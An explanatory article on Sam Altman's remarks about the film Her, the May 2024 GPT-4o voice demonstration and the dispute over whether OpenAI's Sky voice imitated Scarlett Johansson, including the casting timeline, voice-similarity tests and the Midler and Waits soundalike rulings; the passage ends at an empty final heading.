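# Sam Altman, the film Her and OpenAI's voice for ChatGPT

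## What is Her about, and what did Altman say about it before 2024?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company. He co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to build general-purpose AI "that benefits all humanity", in the words of Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language.

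*Her* is a 2013 science fiction romance by Spike Jonze about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI operating system. It received five Academy Award nominations and won for best original screenplay. Altman praised the film at a conference in September 2023. In May 2024 he posted only its title on the day OpenAI demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT. A week later Scarlett Johansson, who voices the AI in the film, objected that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. Much of the argument since then has been about what Altman sees in *Her*.

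### The film

Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix) lives alone in a comfortable apartment in near-future Los Angeles. He has a steady job writing personal letters for people who cannot write their own. His marriage to Catherine, his childhood sweetheart, is over, but he keeps putting off signing the divorce papers. He buys a new operating system that adapts to its user and chooses a female voice for it. The system names herself Samantha.

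The audience hears Samantha but never sees her. She runs on a small device in Theodore's pocket and sees through its camera. At first she is an assistant. Film Stories' *Her*, an essay on Altman and the film, lists some of her tasks: she clears a backlog of emails, helps with the legal side of his divorce and gets him a book deal. She also talks him into a blind date, which goes badly. Afterwards, she and Theodore have a sexual encounter through words alone and become a couple.

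Because Samantha has no body, she finds a woman willing to stand in for her physically, but Theodore is overwhelmed by the strangeness of it and sends the woman home. When Catherine hears about Samantha, she tells him that he cannot handle real human emotions. His old friend Amy, whose marriage has just ended, has also befriended an operating system, one that her husband left behind. She advises Theodore to take his chance of happiness.

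Then Samantha briefly goes offline, and Theodore panics. When she returns, she explains that she and other operating systems have upgraded themselves. He learns that she is talking with thousands of other people while she talks with him, and has fallen in love with hundreds of them. Samantha insists that this only strengthens her love for him. Later she tells him that all the operating systems are leaving, for somewhere she cannot explain in terms he would understand. After they have gone, Theodore writes Catherine a letter of apology and thanks, this time in his own voice. In the last scene, Theodore and Amy sit on the roof of their building looking out over the city, and she rests her head on his shoulder.

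Jonze got the idea for *Her* from a real chatbot. In the early 2000s he read an article about a website where visitors could exchange instant messages with an AI program, and he tried it. He found it thrilling for about twenty seconds, until the replies stopped making sense and he could see how the program worked. He came back to the idea after making *I'm Here* (2010), a short film on similar themes, and wrote the first draft in five months, drawing on his divorce from the director Sofia Coppola.

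Samantha has no face, so the character depends heavily on her voice, and Jonze thought it important enough to recast the part after he had shot the film. The English actress Samantha Morton played Samantha throughout the shoot, speaking her lines from a soundproof booth on set while Phoenix acted opposite her voice. Jonze decided during editing that the character needed something different. He met Johansson in the spring of 2013, worked with her for four months and shot some new scenes that August. *Samantha Morton reveals how she feels about being replaced by Scarlett Johansson* reports a 2026 podcast interview in which Morton recalled that her Samantha was English and "very different", and wished she had had another chance in the booth to try an American accent.

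### The conversation at Dreamforce

Altman's best-known remarks on the film come from Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business software company Salesforce, held in San Francisco from 12 to 14 September 2023 (Salesforce, *AI Unleashed at Dreamforce 2023*, 2023). Salesforce (2023) had announced that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, would talk with Altman after the opening keynote. Tech Monitor reported that Altman joined Benioff on stage after the keynote, and K2 Partnering (2023) included the talk in a round-up of the first day, Tuesday 12 September.

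Altman's travels fit this date. Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an edited transcript, places the conversation a day before he spoke with US lawmakers about AI oversight. Kerr (2023) also reported for the American radio network NPR that he was leaving for Washington soon after his appearance.

Most of the conversation was about other topics, including why language models make things up, what lawmakers misunderstand about AI and whether AI will lead to more surveillance. Altman named *Her* when Benioff asked him for his favourite film of the kind.

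The technology site BGR transcribed the answer, which comes a little over 24 minutes into the video. Altman said that *Her* had got a number of things right that were not obvious at the time. His example was "the whole interaction model with how humans are gonna use an AI", a "conversational language interface" that he called "incredibly prophetic". He added, "And certainly more than a little bit inspired us." He also mentioned the idea that everyone would have "a personalized agent trying to help us" and would talk to it as people talk to ChatGPT. He said most films had assumed that any human dealings with an AI "would be like robots shooting us or something".

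Two other accounts quote parts of the answer that BGR leaves out. FindLaw, a legal information site, quotes Altman as adding that the film was "not just like a prophecy, it's like an influenced shot or whatever". Film Stories quotes him as concluding that *Her* "got something deeply right on the interface". All three quote the remark about inspiration in the same words.

Salesforce's transcript leaves out the words "inspired us" and "influenced shot". Salesforce says in a note at the top that it edited the conversation for clarity and conciseness, and the printed answer is tidier than the spoken one: "The idea of a conversational language interface was incredibly prophetic." Altman then calls it unfair to mock old science fiction films for what they got wrong, says he is amazed by how much they got right, again citing the interface in *Her*, and hopes that Hollywood will find some new tropes.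 The cut looks like ordinary shortening rather than an attempt to hide anything, since Salesforce offered a longer video version on the same page.

The press had also shortened Altman's answer. Global Nerdy's *Her* (2024), a blog post, reproduces the *San Francisco Standard*'s report of 12 September 2023, which quotes Altman praising the film's "interaction models" as prophetic but omits his acknowledgement of a debt to the film. K2 Partnering's round-up has almost the same wording.

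The missing words matter because they change what kind of prediction *Her* was. The match between Jonze's 2013 film and how people used AI ten years later would show striking foresight if the people who built the AI had never thought about the film, but if they had it in mind, the match is partly their own doing. Altman conceded this, rather haltingly, when he spoke of an "influenced shot". He did not say how large the influence was beyond "more than a little bit", and he named no product, designer or decision that the film had shaped. His answer is good evidence that *Her* helped OpenAI to think of conversation as the way to use an AI, but no evidence that anyone at the company wanted a particular voice.

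### What "incredibly prophetic" referred to

In every version of the answer, the phrase applies to the interface. Altman also admired the film's personal agent, which he contrasted with films about killer robots. He did not mention Theodore's loneliness, the love affair, Samantha's hundreds of other lovers or her departure.

Altman praised conversation with a computer, which is broader than the spoken interface in the film because people can also converse by typing. Most people still used ChatGPT that way when he spoke on 12 September 2023, because it could not yet answer aloud. OpenAI launched Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, on 25 September. Altman must have known that the launch was close, and by Johansson's account he offered her the job of voicing ChatGPT that same month, so he may well have had speech in mind on stage.

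Altman was giving a short, unprepared answer at a conference, and praising the film's technology does not mean he dismissed its story. Still, some others in the industry answered much the same question differently. Robison (2023), in *These movies do the best job of accurately capturing AI’s power*, asked ten AI executives and investors for their favourite AI film, and three chose *Her*. Luis Ceze of OctoML admired the "intellectual and emotional connection" between the human and AI characters. Richard Socher of You.com liked the ending, in which the AIs do not destroy humanity but grow bored with it and leave to do their own thing. A.J. Shankar of the legal software company Everlaw chose the film "not for the dramatic emotional angle" but for the idea that everyone would have an always-on assistant with an excellent memory. Altman's answer is closest to Shankar's. Since three of the ten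 chose *Her*, it was not an unusual pick for someone in his position.

### Was it his favourite film?

Many later accounts overstate what Altman said about Her. Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’* (2024) reported that he "once said Her is his favorite film of all time". Global Nerdy called it his "favorite movie", though the quotation it gives a few lines later contains no such claim. The iHeartPodcasts episode *Sam Altman says Her is his favorite movie* also asked whether he had actually seen it.

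Benioff's question was narrower than that. In Salesforce's transcript, the question is "What's your favorite movie featuring AI?", and FindLaw describes it similarly. BGR, K2 Partnering and *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024) say Altman named his favourite science fiction film. Salesforce edited its text, so its wording of the question may not be exact either. But in every version Altman was choosing within a genre, not ranking *Her* above all other films.

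This small error affects the argument somewhat. Few well-known films feature a helpful AI that people use by talking to it, so it is fairly predictable that the head of a chatbot company would pick one of them. "Favourite film of all time" suggests a personal devotion, which makes it easier to believe that he set out to recreate the film, including the voice. Critics who hold that view need to support it with other evidence.

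### Earlier remarks

Little evidence shows what Altman thought of *Her* before Dreamforce. The film came up in March 2023, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether people would have romantic relationships with GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, like the one in the film. Altman replied that some companies already offered romantic AI companions, and said he had no interest in them but understood why other people did. Earlier in the same exchange, he had argued that the public should learn to see these systems as tools, not creatures, and that it was dangerous to treat a tool as a creature. He gave no opinion of the film, but his comments show that, six months before he praised its interface, he had reservations about the kind of attachment it portrays.

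On 1 June 2023, Altman posted that he had finally watched *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film in which a humanoid robot manipulates the man who has come to test her. He called it a "pretty good movie" but said he didn't understand why everyone had told him to see it. Benzinga, a financial news site, reported that some users replied by telling him to watch *Her*.

A few weeks later, he used *Star Trek* to describe his ideal voice interface to *TIME*. Felsenthal and Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is pushing past doubt, into the future*, report that he imagined new hardware like the holodeck, a room where the characters use their voices to summon three-dimensional simulations. He told them that an interface like that feels "fundamentally right". He did not mention *Her* there, whether or not it was already his model for talking to computers.

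The journalist Karen Hao, however, described Altman in June 2025 as "deeply obsessed" with *Her*, according to Film Stories, and said that throughout OpenAI's history he had held it up as what the company should be building. He could have done this in private, leaving no public record. But in the remarks Film Stories quotes, Hao gives no date and none of Altman's own words, and the press accounts of May 2024 trace his liking for the film back only to his appearance at Dreamforce. No known dated remark by Altman about the film itself predates 12 September 2023.

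## What did OpenAI launch on 13 May 2024, and what did the post "her" refer to?

On Monday 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech directly. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model also handles text and images. ChatGPT had been able to talk since Voice Mode launched the previous September, but GPT-4o changed how it produced speech, and therefore how it sounded.

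### How the new voice worked

The original Voice Mode chained three models together, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). A simple model transcribed the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model converted the reply into audio.

The chain was slow, and users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for an answer from GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds from GPT-4. Olivier Godement of OpenAI told VentureBeat that the old version felt "a little laggy".

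It also lost information. The language model, GPT-4, received only a transcript, so it had no direct access to tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers. It would have received the same two words whether a person said "I'm fine" cheerfully or in tears. Because it could produce only text, it could not laugh, sing or put any emotion into the reply.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single neural network for text, images and sound. The model turns audio directly into tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes, without a transcript. It could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 milliseconds on average, which OpenAI compared to human response times in conversation. On average, replies came about 17 times sooner than with GPT-4 and about nine times sooner than with GPT-3.5.

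Mark Chen, a research head at OpenAI, said that users would also be able to interrupt the model, that the multi-second delay was gone, and that the model could recognise and use different emotional styles, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI introduces GPT-4o model, promising real-time conversation*.

These features mattered because people in conversation rarely wait several seconds to reply, and they often interrupt each other. Roose (2024), in *Artificial intelligence's 'Her' era has just arrived*, explained that a delay of about three seconds had spoiled the illusion of talking to a person, and that the new speed restored it. In the film, Samantha replies to Theodore without delay, laughs, teases him and can see what he sees. GPT-4o had a rough equivalent of each of these abilities.

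Before the event, when the voice assistant was still a rumour, TechRadar's *How to watch today's big OpenAI launch* (2024) was already asking whether OpenAI was a step closer to the assistant in Jonze's film *Her*, so the comparison did not depend on hearing the new voice.

### The demonstration and its reception

OpenAI showed the new voice in a livestream that lasted about 25 minutes, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI announces GPT-4o, its new flagship model, promising GPT-level intelligence to everyone*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and her colleagues gathered around a phone. The Verge's *ChatGPT will be able to talk to you like Scarlett Johansson* describes them asking for a bedtime story, telling the assistant to be more expressive, switching it abruptly to a robotic voice and finally having it sing the ending. They also had it interpret between two languages and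 respond to what the phone's camera showed. Gizmodo noted that the assistant sometimes misjudged what the presenters wanted but recovered fairly gracefully.

Much of the reaction was to the voice's manner. In one of OpenAI's videos, it complimented an employee on "rocking an OpenAI hoodie". In another, Fortune (2024) reported, it answered "oh stop it, you're making me blush" after someone called it amazing. It advised a man named Rocky, who was getting ready for a job interview, to run a hand through his hair or "lean into the mad genius vibe". As the presenters tried to wrap up the livestream, it said, "Wow, that's quite the outfit you have on!" According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024), the remark was unprompted and the presenters ignored it.

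The columnist Parmy Olson, writing in The Japan Times (2024), called the voice "strangely seductive". 404 Media's *OpenAI's GPT-4o Isn't 'Her,' It's 'Metropolis'* described "a warm, demure female voice, with a hint of flirtation", and Gizmodo titled its article *People Are Going to Fall in Love With the Flirty GPT-4 Omni*. Many people on X joked about dating an AI model. One user complained that the voice resembled a "female character as written by men", in a post that Walker (2024) collected in *GPT-4o / ChatGPT-4o* for the site Know Your Meme. Long before GPT-4o, critics had objected to the way technology companies give their assistants a gender.

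Murati told NPR that the model was not based on the film, and that even the flirtiness came from user input (Allyn, 2024, *OpenAI releases latest ChatGPT*). If she meant that the model takes its tone from the person talking to it, her explanation fits the blushing line, which followed a compliment, but fits poorly with the uninvited remark about the outfit.

In *Animating AI* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), the linguist Rodney Jones uses the launch to argue that a synthetic voice always sounds like a particular kind of person, rather than human in general. Listeners pick up a few cues, such as breathiness, a giggle or an accent, and supply the rest from people and characters they already know. A voice needs enough of these cues for listeners to recognise the type, but too many make it seem fake or irritating. Listeners in May 2024 disagreed about what type of person they heard and whether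 the cues were overdone. Some were impressed by how human the voice was, some found it far too flirtatious, and others objected to what they heard as an annoying American vocal fry, a creaky way of speaking. Jones adds that the quarrel gave OpenAI a great deal of free publicity and drew attention away from whether the chatbot's answers were accurate.

Jones worked from selected posts and articles, which show the range of reactions but not how common each one was. Still, his account helps explain why so many people thought of *Her*. The film had supplied the best-known example of a warm, playful, female AI voice, so people who heard a chatbot speak that way had an obvious character to associate it with.

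### Altman's hints, in order

The first hints came before the launch. In an episode of the *All-In* podcast released on Friday 10 May, Altman said that really good voice interaction would feel "like a different way to use a computer", and called voice "a hint" of whatever comes after the smartphone. Around the same time he liked a post on X that read "Currently watching Her to prepare for Monday". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says 'Voice Is a Hint' at the Next Big Thing* noted that this was his first like in nearly three months, so it was probably deliberate.

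Altman posted the single word "her" on Monday 13 May, but accounts differ on when. VentureBeat (2024) reports that he posted it during the event, and Olson writes that he did so while his lieutenants were giving the demonstration. The Verge and Laptop Mag's *Sam Altman's GPT-4o joke is perfect for all the wrong reasons* say he posted it after the event.

Timestamps indicate that Altman posted "her" after the livestream had ended, when people online had already had time to start comparing the demonstration with the film. The livestream began at 1 pm US Eastern time, and an updated copy of *How to watch today's big OpenAI launch* has a note, timed at 1:30 pm, that it had finished. The screenshot of Altman's post on Know Your Meme shows a time of 1:45 pm. The site gives its own times in Eastern, and if the screenshot does too, he posted at least 15 minutes after the livestream ended. If the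 screenshot was taken in a time zone further west, the gap was longer.

Altman also published a short blog post, *GPT-4o*, just after the livestream. In it he highlighted that OpenAI was giving people a very capable model for free. He also called the new voice and video mode "the best computer interface I've ever used" and said it "feels like AI from the movies", though he named no film. He credited "human-level response times and expressiveness" for the difference. He looked forward to adding personalisation, access to the user's information and the ability to act on the user's behalf.

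### What the word could have meant

Altman's own words best support the idea that he meant the interface. His blog entry from the same day is about how it feels to talk to a computer, as were his remarks at Dreamforce eight months earlier. In an interview quoted in Cordeiro's *Sam Altman talks P-Doom, AI Girlfriends and the Future Vision*, he said that voice control had never felt natural to him before and that he could not believe how much he loved using this version. Siegler, in *GPT-4o & the End of 'Her'*, defended that kind of enthusiasm against the many people telling Altman to watch the film to the end. He argued that someone can want the technology in a story without wanting the story to come true.

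"Her" can also be read as a pronoun referring to Samantha, which would mean Altman was comparing the product with a character as well as with a way of using computers. He had just watched his colleagues present an assistant with a woman's voice that joked and gave compliments, and his blog entry praised its expressiveness as well as its speed. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her* that OpenAI could have given the model almost any vocal character and chose one close to Samantha.

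Altman may have meant Johansson's voice more specifically. People were making that comparison the same day, and Daily Dot (2024) collected several examples, including a post by the technology journalist Kylie Robison saying that the resemblance "has to be purposeful". TIME's *OpenAI* later took Altman to have hinted that the company had modelled GPT-4o on the film's AI, "down to its voice". Johansson read the post in a similar way when she complained a week later. However, Murati told The Verge in a launch-day briefing that OpenAI had not designed the assistant to sound like Johansson and had had its voices for a while. Altman did not mention the actress or the sound of a particular voice in anything he wrote that day.

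Laptop Mag took the post as a joke in the style of a 2022 craze in which companies posted one word summing up their business. The post's form fits that reading, and so does Altman's earlier like, which suggests that he enjoyed the running comparison. But even as a joke, the post works only if the new ChatGPT resembles the AI in the film.

Altman therefore most likely meant, loosely, that OpenAI had made something like the AI in *Her*. He had often praised the interface, so it was surely part of the comparison. He may also have meant the voice, particularly if he had seen what people were posting, but one word is weak evidence of that and no evidence of how OpenAI had chosen the voice months before.

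Altman does not appear to have explained the post publicly. In his statement of 20 May, he denied that OpenAI had ever intended Sky to resemble Johansson and apologised for not communicating better with her, but he did not mention the post.

Altman did discuss the real-life equivalent of the film's love story in an interview recorded on launch day, which The Logan Bartlett Show released on 14 May as *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* (2024). *Here's what Sam Altman thinks about AGI and having AI girlfriends* (Allie, 2024) quotes him describing online claims that everyone would fall in love with ChatGPT or have a "ChatGPT girlfriend". "I bet not," he said, because people are "so wired to care long-term about other humans". Allie replied that she had already met a man who had made himself an AI boyfriend, and 404 Media likewise described long-standing, devoted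 relationships with chatbots. These cases show that some people already had the kind of attachment shown in the film when OpenAI made its chatbot's voice warmer, though they don't refute Altman's bet about what everyone will do.

### What users received, and when

Hardly any of the people arguing about the voice that week had used it, because on 13 May OpenAI released only GPT-4o's text and image abilities. It promised paying subscribers an early version of the new Voice Mode "in the coming weeks". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described how people saw "4o" in the app, tapped the headphone icon and assumed they were hearing the new system, when they were using the old chain of three models. Many were trying Voice Mode for the first time and were impressed anyway.

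OpenAI released the new version, Advanced Voice Mode, to a limited group of subscribers on 30 July, eleven weeks after the demonstration. It had already withdrawn Sky, so the public never used that voice with speech generated by GPT-4o itself. Digital Trends reported that the feature had four preset voices, would not impersonate other people and blocked any output that departed from the presets.

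OpenAI had begun a wider release to subscribers by 26 September, when Creative Collaboration's *Talking to ChatGPT for the first time is a surreal experience* (2024) appeared. The English version now had nine voices, each with a short description such as "easygoing", and Sky was not among them. In October, The Star's *Who is that you are chatting with?* (2024) found many TikTok videos of people getting the feature to speak in slang, dialects and regional accents. OpenAI has since moved to a newer voice technology, GPT Live, which it released on phones in July 2026. Forlini's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (2026) reported that OpenAI brought it to desktop computers later that month, so that people could give ChatGPT tasks by voice as they worked.

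## Did OpenAI copy Scarlett Johansson's voice?

OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of Voice Mode's five original voices, on 19 May 2024, six days after it demonstrated GPT-4o. Johansson said in a statement the next day, which NPR (2024) was the first to report, that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that Altman had pursued a voice "so eerily similar to mine".

Critics have accused OpenAI of three different things. One is that it cloned Johansson's voice, using recordings of her to make Sky. Another is that it chose an actress because she sounded like Johansson. The mildest is that OpenAI didn't intend the resemblance, but noticed it and then used it to promote ChatGPT.

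Early reports often failed to distinguish between cloning Johansson's voice and using one that sounded like hers. Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*, wrote that OpenAI had used "what is essentially her vocal clone". Johansson had complained that the voice was similar to hers, said Altman's post "her" had insinuated that the similarity was intentional, and wanted to know how OpenAI had made Sky. She had not accused the company of using recordings of her.

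### The two accounts

OpenAI published its account, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*, on 19 May 2024. Three days later, after Johansson had spoken publicly, OpenAI added more dates, including the date Altman first approached her.

| Date | OpenAI's account | Johansson's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | Casting directors issue a call for actors and receive over 400 submissions in under a week. | |
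| May 2023 | The casting team picks 14 actors, then narrows the list for OpenAI, which eventually selects five. | |
| June and July 2023 | The five actors record in San Francisco. | |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman talks to Johansson and her team about her becoming a "sixth voice actor". | Altman asks her to voice the ChatGPT 4.0 system. She dates this only to September. |
| About 18 September 2023 | Johansson declines through her agent. | She declines for personal reasons. |
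| 25 September 2023 | Voice Mode launches with five voices, including Sky. | |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman tells her team about the coming launch and asks if she might reconsider, as a future additional voice. | Altman asks her agent, two days before the demonstration, if she will reconsider. The system comes out "before we could connect". |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o. | She hears the demonstration, and friends and family remark on the likeness. |
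| 15 to 19 May 2024 | OpenAI discusses her concerns with her team, then pauses Sky "out of respect". | Her lawyers send two letters, and OpenAI "reluctantly" agrees to take Sky down. |

The accounts differ on what job Altman offered Johansson. Sky looks more like a substitute for her if he wanted her to be the voice of the whole system than if he wanted her to join five actors OpenAI had already recorded. He may have made the job sound grander than the company later did. Johansson recalled him saying that her voice would comfort people and that she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives", which suggests he wanted her name as well as her voice.

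They also disagree slightly about the date of the second approach. OpenAI says it was Friday 10 May, three days before the Monday demonstration, while Johansson says it was two days before. Either date would have left little time to record a new voice for the launch.

Sky had been in ChatGPT since about a week after Johansson turned Altman down, though her statement gave the impression that it was new. OpenAI could hardly have found, hired and recorded a replacement in a week, but it might have been able to clone a voice that quickly. OpenAI has a tool called Voice Engine that can recreate a voice from a 15-second recording, and Murati said in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (Swisher, 2024) that the company had built it in 2022. The launch date is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI didn't hire a soundalike after Johansson refused, but it isn't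 evidence against cloning.

Some people had noticed the likeness before GPT-4o. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes an earlier description of Sky as "somewhat similar" to Johansson. In May 2024, Sky's delivery became livelier and more flirtatious.

### The actress behind Sky

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) reported that OpenAI hired the actress who recorded the voice in June 2023, three months before Altman approached Johansson. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 years old and had warm, engaging and charismatic voices, but it did not ask for anyone who sounded like Johansson.

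The newspaper also listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky. Her agent, who spoke anonymously out of concern for the actress's safety, said the actress reported that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*.

The voice test is strong evidence against cloning, because OpenAI did not need Johansson's recordings if it had already hired someone who sounded like Sky. But the reporters judged a short sample by ear, and OpenAI supplied the documents. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024) identified the key question as whether the company ever used recordings of Johansson to train or shape Sky. OpenAI says it sampled each voice from the actor it hired. It has not opened its training data to outsiders, and Murati told Swisher that the specific sources were a trade secret. Clips of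 Johansson could conceivably be in the general data even if OpenAI did not use them to make Sky.

The same records are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI wanted a soundalike. It could have picked the actress for her resemblance to Johansson without telling her so. "Warm" and "charismatic" describe Samantha, but almost any company would want those qualities in a voice assistant. OpenAI says the actors later did more work for GPT-4o's voice abilities, and the 2023 casting papers cannot show what direction they received for that work.

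The answer therefore depends largely on who chose Sky. Joanne Jang, who led work on how OpenAI's models behave, told The Washington Post that she kept the project within a small group and that Murati alone made the decisions. She said Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting and was not closely involved. OpenAI also hired a film director, who helped shape ChatGPT's personality, including its reply to users who ask it to be their girlfriend. The reply was that in love it could only be "a cheerleader, not a participant". This is friendly but turns the user down, whereas Samantha falls in love with her user.

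Murati gave Swisher much the same account in June 2024. She said she had selected the voice, Altman had contacted Johansson afterwards, and she and Altman had not discussed it. "We weren't entirely coordinated on this one," she said. She also told NPR that she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her with Sky. If that is true, she could not have picked Sky for the likeness, but the director or the casting team might have had it in mind when they proposed voices.

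Murati and Jang both had reason to defend OpenAI, but their accounts fit the dates. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* identified the main gap, which is that nobody outside the company knows whether Altman privately suggested Johansson to the casting team as an inspiration.

Jang, who had spent many hours listening to the actress who voiced Sky, thought Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, though she acknowledged that both voices were breathy and husky. The actress said in a statement through her agent that the backlash sometimes felt personal because Sky was "just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

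Altman repeated his denial later in May, speaking by video to the United Nations' AI for Good conference in Geneva. "It's not her voice. It's not supposed to be," he told his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, and added that people would disagree about how alike two voices sound. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* noted that Altman did not explain why OpenAI had used a similar voice and Thompson did not press him.

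### What the voice comparisons measured

At NPR's request, Arizona State University's speech lab compared Sky with Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. The researchers took Sky's voice from OpenAI's May demonstrations and used several AI models that rate how similar two voices are. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than those of 98% of the other actresses.

About a dozen of the 600 actresses, or 2 per cent, were closer to Sky than Johansson was. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. The lab also estimated that Sky and Johansson had vocal tracts, the throat and mouth passages that shape a voice, of the same length. But Sky was slightly higher in pitch and less breathy, and more expressive than Johansson is in *Her*. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

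The result supports the listeners who heard a likeness. It does not show cloning, because unrelated people can have similar voices, and a copy of Johansson's voice should not repeatedly score closer to Hathaway's and Russell's. A similarity score also cannot show why someone hired an actress. It is slight evidence that the resemblance was deliberate, because a deliberate soundalike would probably score high, while an actress picked at random would match this closely only about one time in fifty. But OpenAI wanted warm, rich voices, which left fewer actresses to choose from, and NPR commissioned the test only because people had already noticed the resemblance.

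A second comparison, by DeepMedia, addressed cloning directly. Its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, told IT Brew that the company's software had found no evidence of a match between Sky and Johansson's real voice, and that cloning was "very unlikely". DeepMedia sells deepfake detection tools, so the publicity was useful to it, and it shared its results with only one outlet. Gupta also said that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows whether it used Johansson's voice.

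### Did OpenAI trade on the resemblance?

OpenAI had five voices and demonstrated GPT-4o with the one that people had already compared to Johansson's. Its account of the casting does not explain why it used that voice for the demonstration. Altman asked Johansson to reconsider three days before the launch, then posted "her" on launch day. He had also praised *Her* at Dreamforce about a day after first approaching Johansson, so he clearly connected the actress, the film and the product.

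It is harder to show that the company planned to exploit the likeness. If it did, asking Johansson again just before the launch would have been reckless, because it warned her about the product and gave her a new reason to object. Altman's post also came after people online had started making the comparison. He was at least happy to encourage it, even though he knew she had turned him down. It is not known whether anyone chose Sky for the demonstration with Johansson in mind.

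### The soundalike cases

The law on imitating voices comes largely from two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI is based. Both concern the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. The rules vary from state to state, as Android Authority noted in its coverage of the dispute.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court added that not every imitation in an advertisement breaks the law. Ford's advertising agency had wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want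 To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The trial court threw out Midler's claim, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. Midler eventually won $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *J385*, a course page on communication law.

The court also found that a California statute against using a person's voice without permission did not cover Midler's claim, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The same reasoning would apply to Sky if the voice belongs to another actress, but not if it was cloned from Johansson's.

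*Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992) involved Tom Waits, a singer who publicly refused to do commercials. An agency advertising Doritos hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The agency's executive producer worried about the legal risk and recorded another singer as a precaution, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's version. The Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation.

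These rulings give a test that Johansson's claim would have had to meet.

The law protects the sound of a voice but not a style of performing. Johansson could point to the huskiness the two voices share and to the lab's results. OpenAI could reply that much of what reminded people of Samantha was the flirting, laughing and teasing, which are part of style.

The voice must be **distinctive**, meaning that its qualities identify it with one person. Johansson played a lead role in Her using only her voice, and many listeners thought of her without prompting when they heard Sky. But a dozen other voices matched Sky more closely than hers did, which would help OpenAI argue that listeners had recognised a common type of voice.

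Johansson would easily meet the requirement that her voice be widely known. The court in Waits's case rejected the idea that only superstars qualify. OpenAI might object that both rulings involved singers, but the court's reasoning in *Midler* also applies to speech, because it pointed out that people recognise a friend from a few words on the phone.

OpenAI used Sky to sell a product, as part of a paid service and in the service's launch. Both earlier cases involved advertisements, so OpenAI could try to argue that a voice built into the product is different, but the launch demonstration was plainly promotional.

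The hardest part for Johansson would have been proving that OpenAI deliberately imitated her voice. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that company officials conceded at Midler's trial that Hedwig had instructions to imitate her. The Sky actress says she used her natural voice, and OpenAI hired her before it approached Johansson, whereas Midler was approached before Hedwig was hired. But the Ninth Circuit asked why the defendants had wanted Midler to sing "if her voice was not of value to them", and Johansson's lawyers could have asked the same about Altman's two approaches to her. Purvi Patel Albers, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, considered those approaches vital and thought it clear that Johansson's "was the voice they were going for". However, the approaches show only that Altman wanted Johansson, not that anyone told the casting team to find someone who sounded like her.

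The jury in Waits's case had to find that people who knew his voice believed he was singing, not merely that they were "reminded of plaintiff". Johansson said that her closest friends and news outlets could not tell the ChatGPT voice from hers. Many public comparisons were looser. Her husband, Colin Jost, read out a joke on *Saturday Night Live* that week that called the voice "inspired by" her character.

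Lawyers and industry figures disagreed about Johansson's chances in court. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told The Washington Post that she might have a strong case. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, said a jury would probably have to decide whether Sky's voice was identifiable as hers, and that OpenAI would need to explain Altman's post and his late approach to her. The public evidence favored OpenAI on the question of deliberate imitation, though a lawsuit might have revealed internal messages that changed that assessment.

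The test requires deliberate imitation, so a claim that OpenAI had merely taken advantage of an accidental likeness would fit it badly. Johansson might have had a better chance with a federal claim of false endorsement, which the court also allowed Waits to bring. The post "her" would have been more useful evidence for that claim, which concerns whether consumers are likely to think that a person is associated with a product or approves of it.

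### What happened afterwards

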